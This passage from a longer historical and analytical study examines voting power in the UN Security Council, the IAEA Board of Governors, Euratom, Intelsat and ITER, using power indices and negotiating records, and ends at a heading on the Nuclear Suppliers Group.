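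Suppose each state has a 90% chance of supporting a popular proposal. All five permanent members support it 59% of the time. The proposal also needs four of the ten elected members, and it gets fewer than that only about once in 100,000 votes, so elected votes almost never decide the result. A permanent member usually vetoes an unpopular proposal, and elected votes don't matter then either. If each state instead votes by coin toss, the five permanent members all support the proposal only 3% of the time, but their agreement doesn't make the others any more or less likely to support it. Fewer than four elected members support it in 17% of cases, so elected votes can decide the result much more often.

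Picturing the states lining up in random order leads to the same conclusion. An elected member can complete a winning group only if all five permanent members are among the first eight to join, which happens 1.9% of the time. In most orders, the last permanent member joins near the end, after more than enough elected members have joined.

Felsenthal and Machover think Shapley and Shubik's index estimates a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, while Penrose and Banzhaf measured a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. Shapley wrote that "the acquisition of power is the payoff" and gave the Council as one of his examples. But a resolution imposing sanctions affects states whether they voted for it or not, and the winners have no fixed prize to share. Coleman had made a similar objection in 1971. If Felsenthal and Machover are right, the Banzhaf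 figures suit the Council better, and elected members have more power than the Shapley-Shubik figures imply.

The Shapley-Shubik index can also be useful, because Council members bargain over texts. Napel points out that the member who completes the winning group can be seen as the least enthusiastic of those whose votes are needed, so it has the best chance of winning concessions while the text is still open. The Banzhaf index seems better for measuring who can pass or stop a finished draft, while the Shapley-Shubik index may be better for identifying whom the drafters need to please.

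### What abstentions change

Both sets of figures count a permanent member's abstention as a veto, but the Council does not. It first allowed a resolution to pass despite a permanent member's declared abstention in 1946. It extended this practice to members that took no part in a vote in 1947, and to absent members in 1950, when the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and the others voted to help South Korea. Felsenthal and Machover note that no authority has confirmed this reading in a legally binding way, and the text of Article 27 still does not reflect it. Despite this practice, almost all scholars of voting power misstated the rule for decades.

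The practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto makes elected votes more valuable. If all five permanent members vote yes, a resolution needs four elected votes. Each abstention by a permanent member requires one more elected vote, so two abstentions raise the number to six. If all five abstain, nine elected members can pass a resolution by themselves. The six elected members of the old Council could not do this because a resolution needed seven votes.

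Felsenthal and Machover modelled the actual rule by giving each permanent member an equal chance of voting yes, voting no or abstaining. Elected members vote yes or no with equal probability, since an abstention by one of them has the same effect as a no. This gives 3⁵ × 2¹⁰ = 248,832 ways to vote, of which 9,949 pass a resolution, so the power to act rises to 4.0%. Each permanent member's Banzhaf index falls to 10.4% and each elected member's rises to 4.8%, so the ten elected members together have 48%.

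Much of this apparent near-parity comes from how the model defines a decisive vote. A permanent member's vote qualifies only when a one-step change, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no, would defeat the resolution. But permanent members can also go straight from yes to no, and when that change is included, any one of them could defeat all 9,949 successful resolutions. A given elected member could defeat only 30% of them by changing its vote. In the older model without abstentions, an elected member could defeat 10%.

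The result also depends on how often permanent members abstain. Felsenthal and Machover call the assumption of equal chances debatable. If abstentions are rarer than one vote in three, the figures move back towards those of the yes-or-no model. We can safely conclude that abstentions strengthen the elected members, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The objection that states are not coins

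The main objection to all these figures is that they ignore what states want. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made this objection in 1999 to the use of power indices for the European Union, and also argued that the indices could not capture the Union's complicated procedures. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, accept that the standard indices leave out preferences, but reply that the power a rule gives members before anyone knows their preferences is worth studying in its own right.

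That defence is strongest for founders writing a rule that may last for decades. The drafters of 1945 could not have known that China's seat would pass to a communist government. Penrose argued in 1952 that people find their representatives' future decisions hard to predict, so voting is more random than it appears to the voter. Napel claims, more modestly, that power indices can identify who gains and loses from a change in the rules but may be of little help in predicting a particular vote. Scholars have since used the indices in this way to compare plans for enlarging the Council again.

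The objection is stronger once a body is running and people know which states tend to side with each other. Britain, France and the United States are military allies, so treating their votes as independent coin tosses ignores useful information.

O'Neill (1996), in *Power and Satisfaction in the United Nations Security Council*, modified the Shapley-Shubik index to account for likely alliances, which he estimated from General Assembly votes after the breakup of the Soviet Union. By this measure, permanent members with outlying positions, such as China, had especially high voting power, while states without vetoes had almost none.

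If like-minded states tend to join a coalition together, the United States, Britain and France will usually be early supporters of a proposal from Western governments. China, whose views are further away, will often join last and complete the winning group. Most of the elected members will have joined by then, so they cast the deciding vote even less often than they would if states joined in random order.

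O'Neill's figures depend on the alliances of the early 1990s and on votes in the Assembly. Governments may vote differently in the Council, where a decision could lead to sanctions or war. A high index also does not mean that a state gets its way. An isolated permanent member can hold out for changes to other states' drafts, but to pass its own draft it needs eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

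## The IAEA Board: seats for the technically advanced, 1955 to 1973

The founders of the IAEA faced a milder form of the problem the Security Council's designers had faced. A few states had the uranium, the reactors and the expertise, and an agency without them would have had nothing to offer. The founders reserved seats on the agency's Board of Governors for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and let the Board decide each year which states those were. The treaty did not name these states or give them a veto.

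The agency grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He proposed a much smaller body than the authority in the Baruch Plan. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and fissionable material from their own stocks, and the agency would store it, distribute it for peaceful uses such as electricity, and check that recipients did not divert it to weapons.

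The United States drafted the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, with Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal and South Africa. In the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, Bertrand Goldschmidt, who represented France on the Board for 23 years, describes these partners as the main nuclear powers and uranium producers. The states that expected to supply the agency therefore wrote its first governing rules.

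### Why the drafters rejected weighted votes and permanent seats

The drafters considered giving members votes in proportion to their contributions, as the IMF does. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both worked for the American negotiator, write in *Atoms for Peace* that the drafters dropped the idea largely because they could not compare contributions of different materials. IMF members all pay in money, but the agency would have had to decide how many votes a tonne of uranium ore was worth compared with a kilogram of enriched uranium.

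They also studied permanent seats for the leading atomic powers, but rejected them because nobody could write criteria that would hold for the long term. In July 1955 the Soviet Union, which was negotiating separately with the United States, insisted that no state should have a privileged position in the agency. But in October it asked for permanent Board seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council. That would have given a permanent seat to China, which had little or no nuclear industry, but not to Canada, which had one.

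The eight states' draft of August 1955 proposed a Board of sixteen members. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and fissionable material, and five to the main producers and contributors of source material (uranium and thorium). The General Conference, made up of all the agency's members, would elect the other six.

### The twelve-nation talks of 1956

The United States sent the draft to 84 governments, and about forty replied. Many objected to the Board, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a study of the agency's archives for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Israel said it knew of no major organisation with "so tortuous a method" of choosing its governing body. Burma feared that the producers' seats would create a monopoly, and Denmark feared a new division of states into unequal groups. Egypt argued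 that countries claiming a seat because of their superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it.

Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union then joined the original eight, and the twelve met in Washington from February to April 1956. Belgium, one of the largest uranium producers at the time, defended the producers' seats as a right, arguing that they were the states "without whom there would be no Agency". India's delegate thought a few industrial countries were likely to dominate the Board and warned that this would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any that has been experienced hitherto".

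India also proposed dividing the world into eight areas, and the twelve adopted a slightly altered version of its list. This addressed much of India's complaint, because each area would have at least one seat for its most advanced state. It also helped India, the obvious choice in South Asia.

The twelve settled on a Board of 23, ten of them elected. They also dropped the requirement that the leading states contribute anything. Denmark and Iran tried to restore it that autumn, when more than eighty states met in New York to approve the Statute. The Danish delegate argued that nobody would want an advanced state on the Board if it refused to help the others. South Africa replied that contributions were hard to value, the same difficulty that had ruled out weighted votes. Denmark and Iran then withdrew their amendment. Bechhoefer and Stein concluded that the top five atomic powers had, in effect,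 permanent membership for as long as they kept their lead, whether or not they gave the agency anything.

African and Middle Eastern states, which shared one area, wanted a second elected seat. Liberia proposed making Africa and the Middle East separate areas and lost by 31 votes to 15. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed keeping one area but guaranteeing it two elected seats. Mexico said Latin America would then ask for a guarantee too. The vote was tied at 26 each, so the amendment failed.

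All twelve negotiating states defended their text, arguing that changing one part would unravel the rest. The conference approved the article on the Board by 71 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The critics did get a promise that the General Conference would take up a review of the Statute at its fifth annual session, much as opponents of the veto had been promised a review conference in 1945.

### The 23 seats

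Article VI of the Statute, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958), sets out six kinds of seat. The outgoing Board filled the first four and the General Conference the other two. The last column lists who held the seats after the first General Conference, according to Mayhew's study.

| Seats | Who qualified | Holders in October 1957 |
|---|---|---|
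| 5 | The members most advanced in nuclear technology anywhere | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| 5 | The most advanced member in each area without one of those five | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| 2 | Uranium producers, from a list of Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |
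| 7 | One elected member from each area except North America | Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Romania, South Korea |
| 3 | Elected members from any area | Guatemala, Peru, Turkey |

The seats in the second row depend on who holds those in the first. In 1957 the five leading states came from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe, so the other five areas each got a designated seat for their own most advanced state. A state's chance of a designated seat therefore depended on the other states in its area as well as its own technology. Italy could have had a larger nuclear programme than South Africa and still not received a designated seat, because Britain and France already represented Western Europe.

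The size of the Board could also change. If the Board had decided that Japan had overtaken France, Japan would have moved into the top five, the Far East would no longer have needed an area seat, and France would have lost its place. The Board would have shrunk to 22 members.

The Statute named states only for the uranium producers' seats. These were the weakest seats that the outgoing Board filled, because no state could hold one two years running. The four producers therefore took turns. Czechoslovakia and Portugal sat in 1957, Belgium and Poland in 1960, and Czechoslovakia and Portugal again in 1963. Each pair had one communist state and one NATO member, although the Statute did not require this. The ban on consecutive terms also applied to the technical-assistance seat, which went to Sweden in 1957, Finland in 1960 and Norway in 1963.

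### How the Board chooses its own members

The Board designates members for the coming year at least sixty days before the General Conference meets. A designated state serves for one year, and the Board can designate it again any number of times. An elected state serves for two years and then cannot hold an elected seat for the next term.

Because the first Board had no predecessor, a Preparatory Commission of the twelve negotiating states and six others made the first designations. The Commission filled thirteen seats, giving twelve to its own members and one to Sweden. After the General Conference held its elections, seventeen of the Commission's eighteen members were on the Board. The exception was Belgium, which was waiting its turn as a producer.

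The ten states that held designated seats in 1957 held them again in 1960, according to the IAEA's *The Fourth Board of Governors*. By September 1963 the only change was that Argentina had replaced Brazil in Latin America's designated seat. Brazil stayed on the Board because the General Conference had elected it. The two countries had exchanged seats, and by 1973 they had exchanged back. The ban on immediate re-election applied only within the elected seats, so two neighbours of similar standing could both stay on the Board by taking turns in the designated one.

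Several features of the procedure favoured the states already on the Board. The Statute did not define technical advancement, so a challenger could not cite a figure to claim a seat. The states whose seats were in question also voted on the decision. Designation needed only a simple majority, and the states that the previous Board had designated held 13 of the 23 votes. They included both the United States and the Soviet Union, so they rarely agreed on much, but each had a reason to leave the others' seats alone to protect its own.

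The record up to 1973 doesn't show whether the Board ignored better candidates. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada did lead the field in 1957, and a nuclear industry takes many years to build, so an honest judge might have picked most of the same states each time.

### One vote each

Each member of the Board, including those with designated seats, has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting. The Statute requires a two-thirds majority for the budget and lets the Board decide, by simple majority, to require one for other matters. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require two thirds to appoint the Director General (who heads the staff), to change or suspend the rules, and to reopen a question within four months of deciding it.

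Abstentions do not count as votes, and a tied proposal fails. Two thirds of the members must attend, which meant sixteen on the original Board of 23. If all sixteen voted, nine could carry an ordinary decision. If six of the sixteen abstained, six votes were enough. The same rules applied to the Board's most serious business, including its votes on Iran's nuclear programme half a century later.

No state can block a Board decision alone. Every member of the 1957 Board had the same share of power, 1/23 or 4.3%, on either of the power indices described earlier. A permanent member of the Security Council at that time had 18% to 20%. A designated state's advantage is that it sits on the Board every year, while most other members wait years between two-year terms.

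The advantage matters because the Board runs the agency. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects part of the Board, admits new members on the Board's recommendation and approves the Director General. It can approve the budget or send it back with recommendations, but it can't write its own. At the New York conference in 1956, Poland proposed letting the General Conference set the agency's general policy, but delegates rejected the proposal by 37 votes to 24.

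The leading states also have no veto over changes to the Statute. An amendment needs approval by two thirds of those voting in the General Conference, after the Board has commented, and then acceptance by two thirds of the agency's members. This made the Board much easier to change than the Security Council, and members changed it twice in sixteen years.

### From 23 seats to 25

The first enlargement began with a promise that some states thought the others had broken. According to South Africa's delegate, the twelve negotiating states had reached an unwritten understanding in 1956 that, of the three elected seats open to any area, two would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. He told the Board in February 1961 that not every government had committed itself to this "gentleman's agreement".

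At the first election, in 1957, Guatemala and Peru won Latin America's two seats. Turkey won the third seat, and Morocco, the candidate of Africa and the Middle East, lost. That left Africa and the Middle East with one elected member, Egypt, in addition to South Africa, which held the designated seat. In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment that would improve the area's representation.

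Mayhew describes three responses, including one from South Africa and one from Argentina. South Africa proposed two more elected seats, intended for Africa and the Middle East. Argentina, worried that Latin America would lose out in the elections, proposed two more designated seats instead, one for each area.

The Soviet Union wanted to replace the whole system with a Board made up of socialist, capitalist and neutral states in equal thirds, which it argued would reflect the world as it was. It complained that the existing formula gave the Western powers and their allies an "automatic voting majority". It had some grounds for this, since only three of the 23 members in 1960 were communist states (the Soviet Union, Poland and Bulgaria). Equal thirds would have given the communist states seven or eight seats, and neutral states would have decided any dispute between the other two blocs. But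 the plan would also have allocated seats by political alignment instead of technology or region. The Soviet Union never formally proposed it, and the other members went on discussing how to add a few seats.

Iraq and Mexico combined the claims of the two areas in one proposal. It would raise the number of elected seats from ten to twelve and guarantee three to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East. Every Board member except Argentina said it would support this, although Canada did so "without enthusiasm". The General Conference adopted the amendment in October 1961.

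The same conference then held its yearly election and again chose no African state. India's delegate called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". Britain persuaded the Board to invite two African states to take part without a vote until the amendment took effect. Some members called this second-class membership. Ghana and Tunisia accepted and took their places in September 1962, after another election in which no African candidate won.

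The amendment came into force in February 1963, and that September Congo, Iran and Morocco held the three elected seats for Africa and the Middle East. An informal understanding had failed to get the area a second elected seat, because a majority of the General Conference could ignore the understanding at each election. Once the Statute guaranteed the seats, the majority could choose only which states from the area would fill them.

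### From 25 seats to 34

The second enlargement followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968. States without nuclear weapons that joined it promised not to acquire them and had to accept IAEA inspections to verify this. The Board would supervise inspections in dozens of countries, most of which had no seat on it. In September 1968 a UN conference of states without nuclear weapons recommended a broader Board with more developing countries, and the agency's General Conference then asked the Board to review Article VI of the IAEA Statute.

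The review lasted from 1969 to 1970. Singapore's delegate compared the article to a hornets' nest, best left alone. Members reopened nearly every question from 1956, including how to measure technical advancement. Belgium wanted to allocate some seats by the capacity of a state's nuclear power stations and by its fuel industry. These criteria would have come close to the proof Egypt had asked for, but the idea did not win enough support.

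Pakistan proposed permanent seats for the states with nuclear weapons, arguing that no other members could claim them. The United States acknowledged during the debate that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". Ten of these were presumably the usual holders of the designated seats, and the eleventh may have been whichever of Argentina and Brazil was sitting as an elected member. Pakistan's plan would have sharply cut the number of lasting seats, and Canada, India and Japan would have lost theirs. It would also have made nuclear weapons the qualification for a permanent seat in an agency whose job was to stop their spread. The proposal found little support.

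The most popular plan, led by Italy, expanded the existing formula. Its final version raised the number of states designated as the most advanced in the world from five to nine, and the number of elected members from 12 to 22. It abolished the seats for uranium producers and for a supplier of technical assistance. Delegates had already expected in 1956 that many more states would start producing uranium, which would have made a list of four producers hard to defend. The plan also made Africa a separate area and combined the Middle East with South Asia.

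The Soviet Union preferred a Board of 31, arguing that developing countries would have more weight on a smaller one. It warned that upsetting the 1956 balance might discourage states from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its allies objected mainly to the new designated seats, because they expected two of them to go to Western Europe.

The Board could not agree, and in July 1970 it sent five rival plans to the General Conference without a recommendation. Even so, 20 of its 25 members had spoken for the Italian plan and three, all communist states, for the Soviet one. The General Conference approved the Italian plan by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. The plan needed 42 of the 63 votes cast, so the Soviet Union and its allies fell well short of a blocking minority. The amendment came into force in June 1973.

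| | 1957 | 1963 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated seats for advanced states | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Producers and technical assistance | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Elected seats | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 23 | 25 | 34 |
| Votes for a simple majority, if all members vote | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Votes for two thirds, if all members vote | 16 | 17 | 23 |

The twelve designated members in September 1973 were the ten from 1957 plus West Germany and Italy, which had both built up large nuclear industries since the 1950s. The two countries took new seats, so no sitting member was displaced. Adding seats was the easiest way for the Board to recognise a rising state, because the sitting members lost only a little of their share of the vote. It also made the Board bigger. Members did the same in 1984, when they agreed to add a designated seat for China.

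The designated states lost some control when the Board was enlarged. Until 1973 the members that the outgoing Board had chosen held a majority of the votes, although on the Board of 25 it was a majority of one. Afterwards they held 12 of 34 votes and needed the support of at least six elected members to carry any ordinary decision, including the next year's designations. Twelve votes were still just enough to block a budget or the appointment of a Director General, if all twelve voted together and every member took part.

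## Weighted votes in Euratom, Intelsat and ITER, 1957 to the present

The drafters of the IAEA Statute gave up on weighted votes because they could not compare contributions of different nuclear materials. Three other technology bodies gave their members unequal votes. The founders of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, negotiated how many votes each member would have. The satellite organisation Intelsat based votes on telephone traffic, and the fusion project ITER bases them on contributions.

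### Euratom: six states and seventeen votes

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands created Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together. Each government sent one minister to Euratom's Council. A Commission of five members, who could not take instructions from any government, drafted proposals on many matters for the Council to vote on.

Under Article 118 of the Euratom treaty (CVCE, 1997), each of the six states had one vote by default, and a majority decided. Some decisions, such as adopting the budget, needed a qualified majority of 12 out of 17 votes. For these, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one.

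Luxembourg therefore had 5.9% of the votes, although it paid only 0.2% of the budget. But when the Council voted on a Commission proposal, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. Every other state had an even number of votes, so any group of them had an even total. Luxembourg could have changed the result only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible. A threshold of 11 or 13 would have given it some influence.

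The other five states could form seven winning groups. The three large states, France, Germany and Italy, had 12 votes between them, so they could win without the others or with Belgium, the Netherlands or both. Any two of the large states could also win with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Each large state was essential to five of the seven groups, and Belgium and the Netherlands were essential to three each. On the Banzhaf index, each large state therefore had 5/21 of the power, or 23.8%, and Belgium and the Netherlands had 3/21 each, or 14.3%.

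Luxembourg did have some power when the treaty did not require a Commission proposal, because the 12 votes then had to come from at least four states. France, Germany and Italy needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. This rule presumably protected the smaller states when the independent Commission had not drafted the text. Smaller states had a different protection on Commission proposals, which the Council could amend only by unanimous vote. The three large states could pass or reject the Commission's text, but they could not change it if Luxembourg objected.

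The treaty weighted votes on the research and investment budget differently. Each state's votes closely followed its contribution, and a decision needed 67 votes out of 100.

| | Votes (12 of 17 needed) | Power on a Commission proposal | Power when four states must agree | Votes on the research budget (67 of 100 needed) | Power on the research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 23.8% | 21.4% | 30 | 30.4% |
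| Germany | 4 | 23.8% | 21.4% | 30 | 30.4% |
| Italy | 4 | 23.8% | 21.4% | 23 | 13.0% |
| Belgium | 2 | 14.3% | 16.7% | 9 | 13.0% |
| Netherlands | 2 | 14.3% | 16.7% | 7 | 13.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0% | 2.4% | 1 | 0% |

On the research budget, Italy had more than three times as many votes as the Netherlands but the same power. France and Germany together had 60 votes and needed seven more to pass the budget, which Italy, Belgium or the Netherlands could each supply. If either France or Germany opposed it, the other needed the votes of all three. Italy's extra votes never made a difference, although it paid 23% of the research budget and the Netherlands paid 6.9%.

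New members could increase a state's power even as its share of the votes fell. The European Economic Community, which the same six states founded alongside Euratom, began with the same weights. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, it gave its four largest members ten votes each and Luxembourg two, and required 41 of 58 votes for a Commission proposal, according to EUR-Lex's *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its Banzhaf index rose from zero to 1.6%, because the other members' votes in favour could now total 39 or 40, so Luxembourg's two votes could decide the outcome.

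Governments renegotiated the weights at each enlargement but kept the threshold at about 71% of the votes. With fifteen members, the threshold was 62 of 87 votes, according to ITCILO's *Glossary*. The European Union has since replaced the weights, and a Commission proposal now needs 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the Union's population. Population figures are easy to update, and the Council of the European Union (2025) did so by replacing an annex to its rules of procedure.

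### Intelsat: a majority owner that needed partners

In 1964 the United States and its partners, mostly Western countries, agreed to build a single satellite system for international telephone calls and other communications. Their treaty, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a percentage quota. The quota set the member's share of the costs, its share of the ownership and its number of votes. The founders based quotas on international telephone traffic and long-distance domestic calls. Because the same quota set both votes and costs, a country that claimed more traffic to gain votes would also have had to pay more.

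The United States had a quota of 61% in Intelsat. Britain had 8.4%, France and Germany had 6.1% each, and fifteen other countries shared the remaining 18.4%. Every member with at least 1.5% sat on the governing committee, and smaller members could combine their quotas to share a seat. The committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast could decide ordinary business, so the United States could pass it alone. However, a meeting also required the attendance of other members with at least 8.5 votes between them, so the others could prevent a meeting by staying away.

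Fourteen important matters had a stricter rule. They included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, charges and the terms on which new members joined. For these, the supporters' total vote had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. In 1964 the United States had 61 votes, so a decision needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 between them, so the United States had a veto but could not act without partners.

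The figure of 12.5 meant that the United States needed European support, because Australia, Canada and Japan, the only other members outside Europe, had 8.5 votes between them. The European members had 30.5 and could block a decision if they voted together. But if Britain, France or Germany sided with the United States and the other three non-European members, the decision passed. According to Forethought, Britain had successfully insisted that European countries should be free to vote separately.

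If the committee could not agree within sixty days on a decision about building the first global system, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5. Australia, Canada and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States no longer needed any European votes. The Europeans could delay such a decision for two months, but they could not stop it unless one of those three joined them. The lower requirement covered the choice of satellite and the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build the system, but not later systems, charges or the admission of members.

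These calculations were exact only at the start, because quotas shrank as new members joined. The treaty limited the newcomers' combined quota to 17%, so their arrival alone could not take the United States below 50.6%. At that limit, Australia, Canada and Japan would have had only about 7.1 votes together, and the United States would have needed at least one partner besides them, even after sixty days.

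### Why the United States accepted limits

The United States could have built a satellite system by itself, but according to Forethought it gave up some control to get the good publicity of an international organisation. Practical reasons probably mattered too. The partners agreed to pay 39% of the cost, or $78 million of an estimated $200 million. The satellites would also have had little value unless foreign telephone companies used them. An international call needs a ground station at each end, and the treaty left ground stations out of the jointly owned system, so other countries had to provide their own.

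The United States also gave up fairly little under the limits. It kept its veto on important matters and a majority on ordinary business. The American quota belonged to the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a company incorporated in Washington. Comsat also managed the whole system, recommending the design of the satellites and choosing the contractors, although contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. When bids were equally good, Comsat and the committee were supposed to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their quotas, so American companies could expect most of the orders.

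In return, the United States accepted that the arrangement was temporary. The treaty required the committee to propose permanent arrangements by January 1969, under which every member was to have a chance to help set general policy. Governments met in Washington that February, and one of the conference's committees considered the organisation's structure and voting, according to INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

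The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, after two thirds of the old treaty's members had approved it, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Votes were now based on each member's use of the satellites, with the United States capped at 40% of the vote.

The United States also lost its veto. Important decisions of the new board needed either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three board members, whatever their shares. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent the others from reaching two thirds, but it needed three allies on the board to block the second route. Amending the treaty similarly required the approval of either two thirds of the member states, with two thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states regardless of investment.

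Intelsat's old treaty stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so the United States might have kept its majority by refusing every draft. But any member could leave on three months' notice, and a global telephone network becomes less useful with each country that leaves. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which suggests a similar body for advanced AI, concludes that Intelsat served both the United States and its allies better than an American system would have. That conclusion depends on a guess about how an American system would have fared, but Intelsat did last in this form until 2001, when its members privatised it.

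### ITER: weights for routine decisions, unanimity for the rest

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, which represents Europe as a single member. Their treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006, Official Journal of the European Union), requires the members' votes to reflect their contributions. Europe contributes about 45% of the construction costs and the other six about 9% each.

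The treaty limits what these votes can decide. ITER's Council must agree unanimously on twelve kinds of decision, including

- the appointment of the Director-General, the main management structure and the staff regulations
- the total budget and how members share the cost
- new members and amendments to the treaty
- loans, compensation for accidents and waivers of legal immunity
- policy on exports and the spread of nuclear weapons.

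Decisions on the voting system also require unanimity. On other matters, such as the annual budget, the accounts, senior staff and technical documents, members must first seek consensus and use weighted votes only if that fails. Europe could therefore outvote India on the annual budget if it had enough partners, but India, which pays about 9%, can block any increase in the total budget.

Europe can also veto any decision on safety, licensing or environmental protection because it hosts the reactor. It would keep this veto even if its share of the costs fell.

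The treaty leaves each member's exact number of votes and the threshold to the Council's rules of procedure. The European Commission reported that negotiators drafted those rules alongside the treaty, for the Council to adopt once the treaty was in force. Europe's power depends heavily on the threshold they chose. Suppose Europe has five votes and each other member has one, which closely matches their contributions.

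| Threshold | Votes needed, out of 11 | Partners Europe needs | Can the other six win without Europe? | Europe's Banzhaf index | Each other member's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 | 1 | Yes, if all six agree | 84% | 2.7% |
| Two thirds | 8 | 3 | No | 41% | 9.8% |

Europe's power index is twice as high under a simple majority as under the two-thirds rule, even though only the two-thirds rule gives it a veto. Under a simple majority, Europe can win a vote with any one of its six partners, so no single partner has much bargaining power.

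ITER's long list of unanimous decisions fits Posner and Sykes's prediction that groups with dissimilar members will choose high voting thresholds. China, Russia and the United States are military rivals, and none of them would want the others to decide how much it pays or which nuclear technology it shares. Intelsat's founders had more in common, and their project could not start without one particular member.

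### How the measures and their updates differed

Each organisation had to decide what to measure, and then what to do when the measurements changed.

| | Euratom, 1957 | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Negotiation; close to contributions for the research budget | Telephone traffic | Use of the satellites | Contributions |
| Largest share of votes | 23.5%, for each of three states | 61% | 40% at most | About 45% |
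| How weights change | Treaty amendment, which every member must ratify | Shares shrink as members join | Shares follow use | Unanimous vote of the Council |
| Examples of decisions outside the weights | Contributions and new members, by unanimity | None by unanimity; some amendments also need two thirds of members | Treaty amendments, partly or wholly by number of states | Total budget, new members and amendments, by unanimity |

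Euratom's founders wrote contributions and votes into the treaty, which made both hard to change. The Council could revise contributions by a unanimous vote, but the votes on the research budget could change only if every member ratified an amendment. A state's votes could therefore stop matching its payments. The rule Intelsat adopted in 1973 avoided this problem by basing shares on use.

ITER's members agreed that Europe's share of the costs would fall to 34% once the reactor is running. Europe's votes should then fall too, since the treaty ties them to contributions. But any change to the voting system needs a unanimous vote, so Europe could delay the loss.

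Governments do not always make weights proportional to size. The governing board of Europe's agency for ITER had 70 votes in 2009, according to F4E (2009). The largest countries, such as Germany, had five each, and Luxembourg and Malta had one each. Germany has more than a hundred times as many people as Luxembourg, so this scale gave the small states far more formal voting power per person.

### The dispute over weighted votes

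Developing countries object that weighted votes let rich states control decisions, including those that mainly affect the poor. At the IMF, they complain that they have too few votes and that the lenders set loan conditions too strictly. Weights can also outlast the payments that justified them. According to a passage Forethought quotes, ownership shares in the World Bank were close to contributions at first, but some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have more influence than their current costs justify.

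In the 1960s and 1970s developing countries campaigned for other voting systems. In 1964 they secured a new UN trade body, the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which gave formal voting roles to political blocs instead of weighting votes by trade. Some developing countries still accepted weighted votes in development banks and in agreements on commodities such as coffee. The World Bank's agency for insuring foreign investments compromised by adjusting its weights so that developed and developing countries have equal total votes.

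Defenders of weighted votes usually reply that large contributors will otherwise stay out, and Forethought cites the absence of the United States from the International Seabed Authority. Governments planned the Authority before anyone could mine the deep seabed commercially, hoping to prevent conflict and overuse. It would license mining companies and share the royalties among its members. Developing countries, which expected to receive royalties but had no mining companies, had good reason to want equal votes. The states that would provide the money and technology wanted more control.

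A new agreement in 1994 created the council's chambers, which let the largest investors block decisions. The council must agree unanimously on how to share out the royalties.

The evidence that the United States stayed out for lack of weighted votes is weak. The 1994 agreement also offered it a guaranteed council seat, by reserving one for the country that had the largest economy when the underlying convention took effect. The American government signed the agreement that year, which suggests it found the voting rules tolerable, but the Senate never gave its consent. Senators opposed to the treaty had other objections, including the payment of royalties to an international body, so weighted votes might not have won them over.

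Large contributors have sometimes accepted equal votes. The European physics laboratory CERN gives each member state one vote, although some outside observers pressed for weighted votes when it began. Western powers joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade on equal terms because it was mainly a place to negotiate and was easy to leave. But they did not establish the International Trade Organization, the more ambitious body planned alongside it, and Forethought attributes this to the organization's lack of weighted votes.

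Weighted voting seems to cause less conflict when an organisation has a narrow task and members accept how it measures their shares. The legal scholar Stephen Zamora observed in 1980 that economic bodies with weighted votes also relied most on consensus. He attributed this to well-defined tasks, objective criteria and competent staff. Intelsat's first committee likewise settled most matters without a vote. Forethought tentatively concludes that weighted votes could work among Western allies, and notes that Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes. It also warns that states may accept weighted votes only in lending institutions, or where members pay large sums.

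## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: every member must agree, 1974 to 2026

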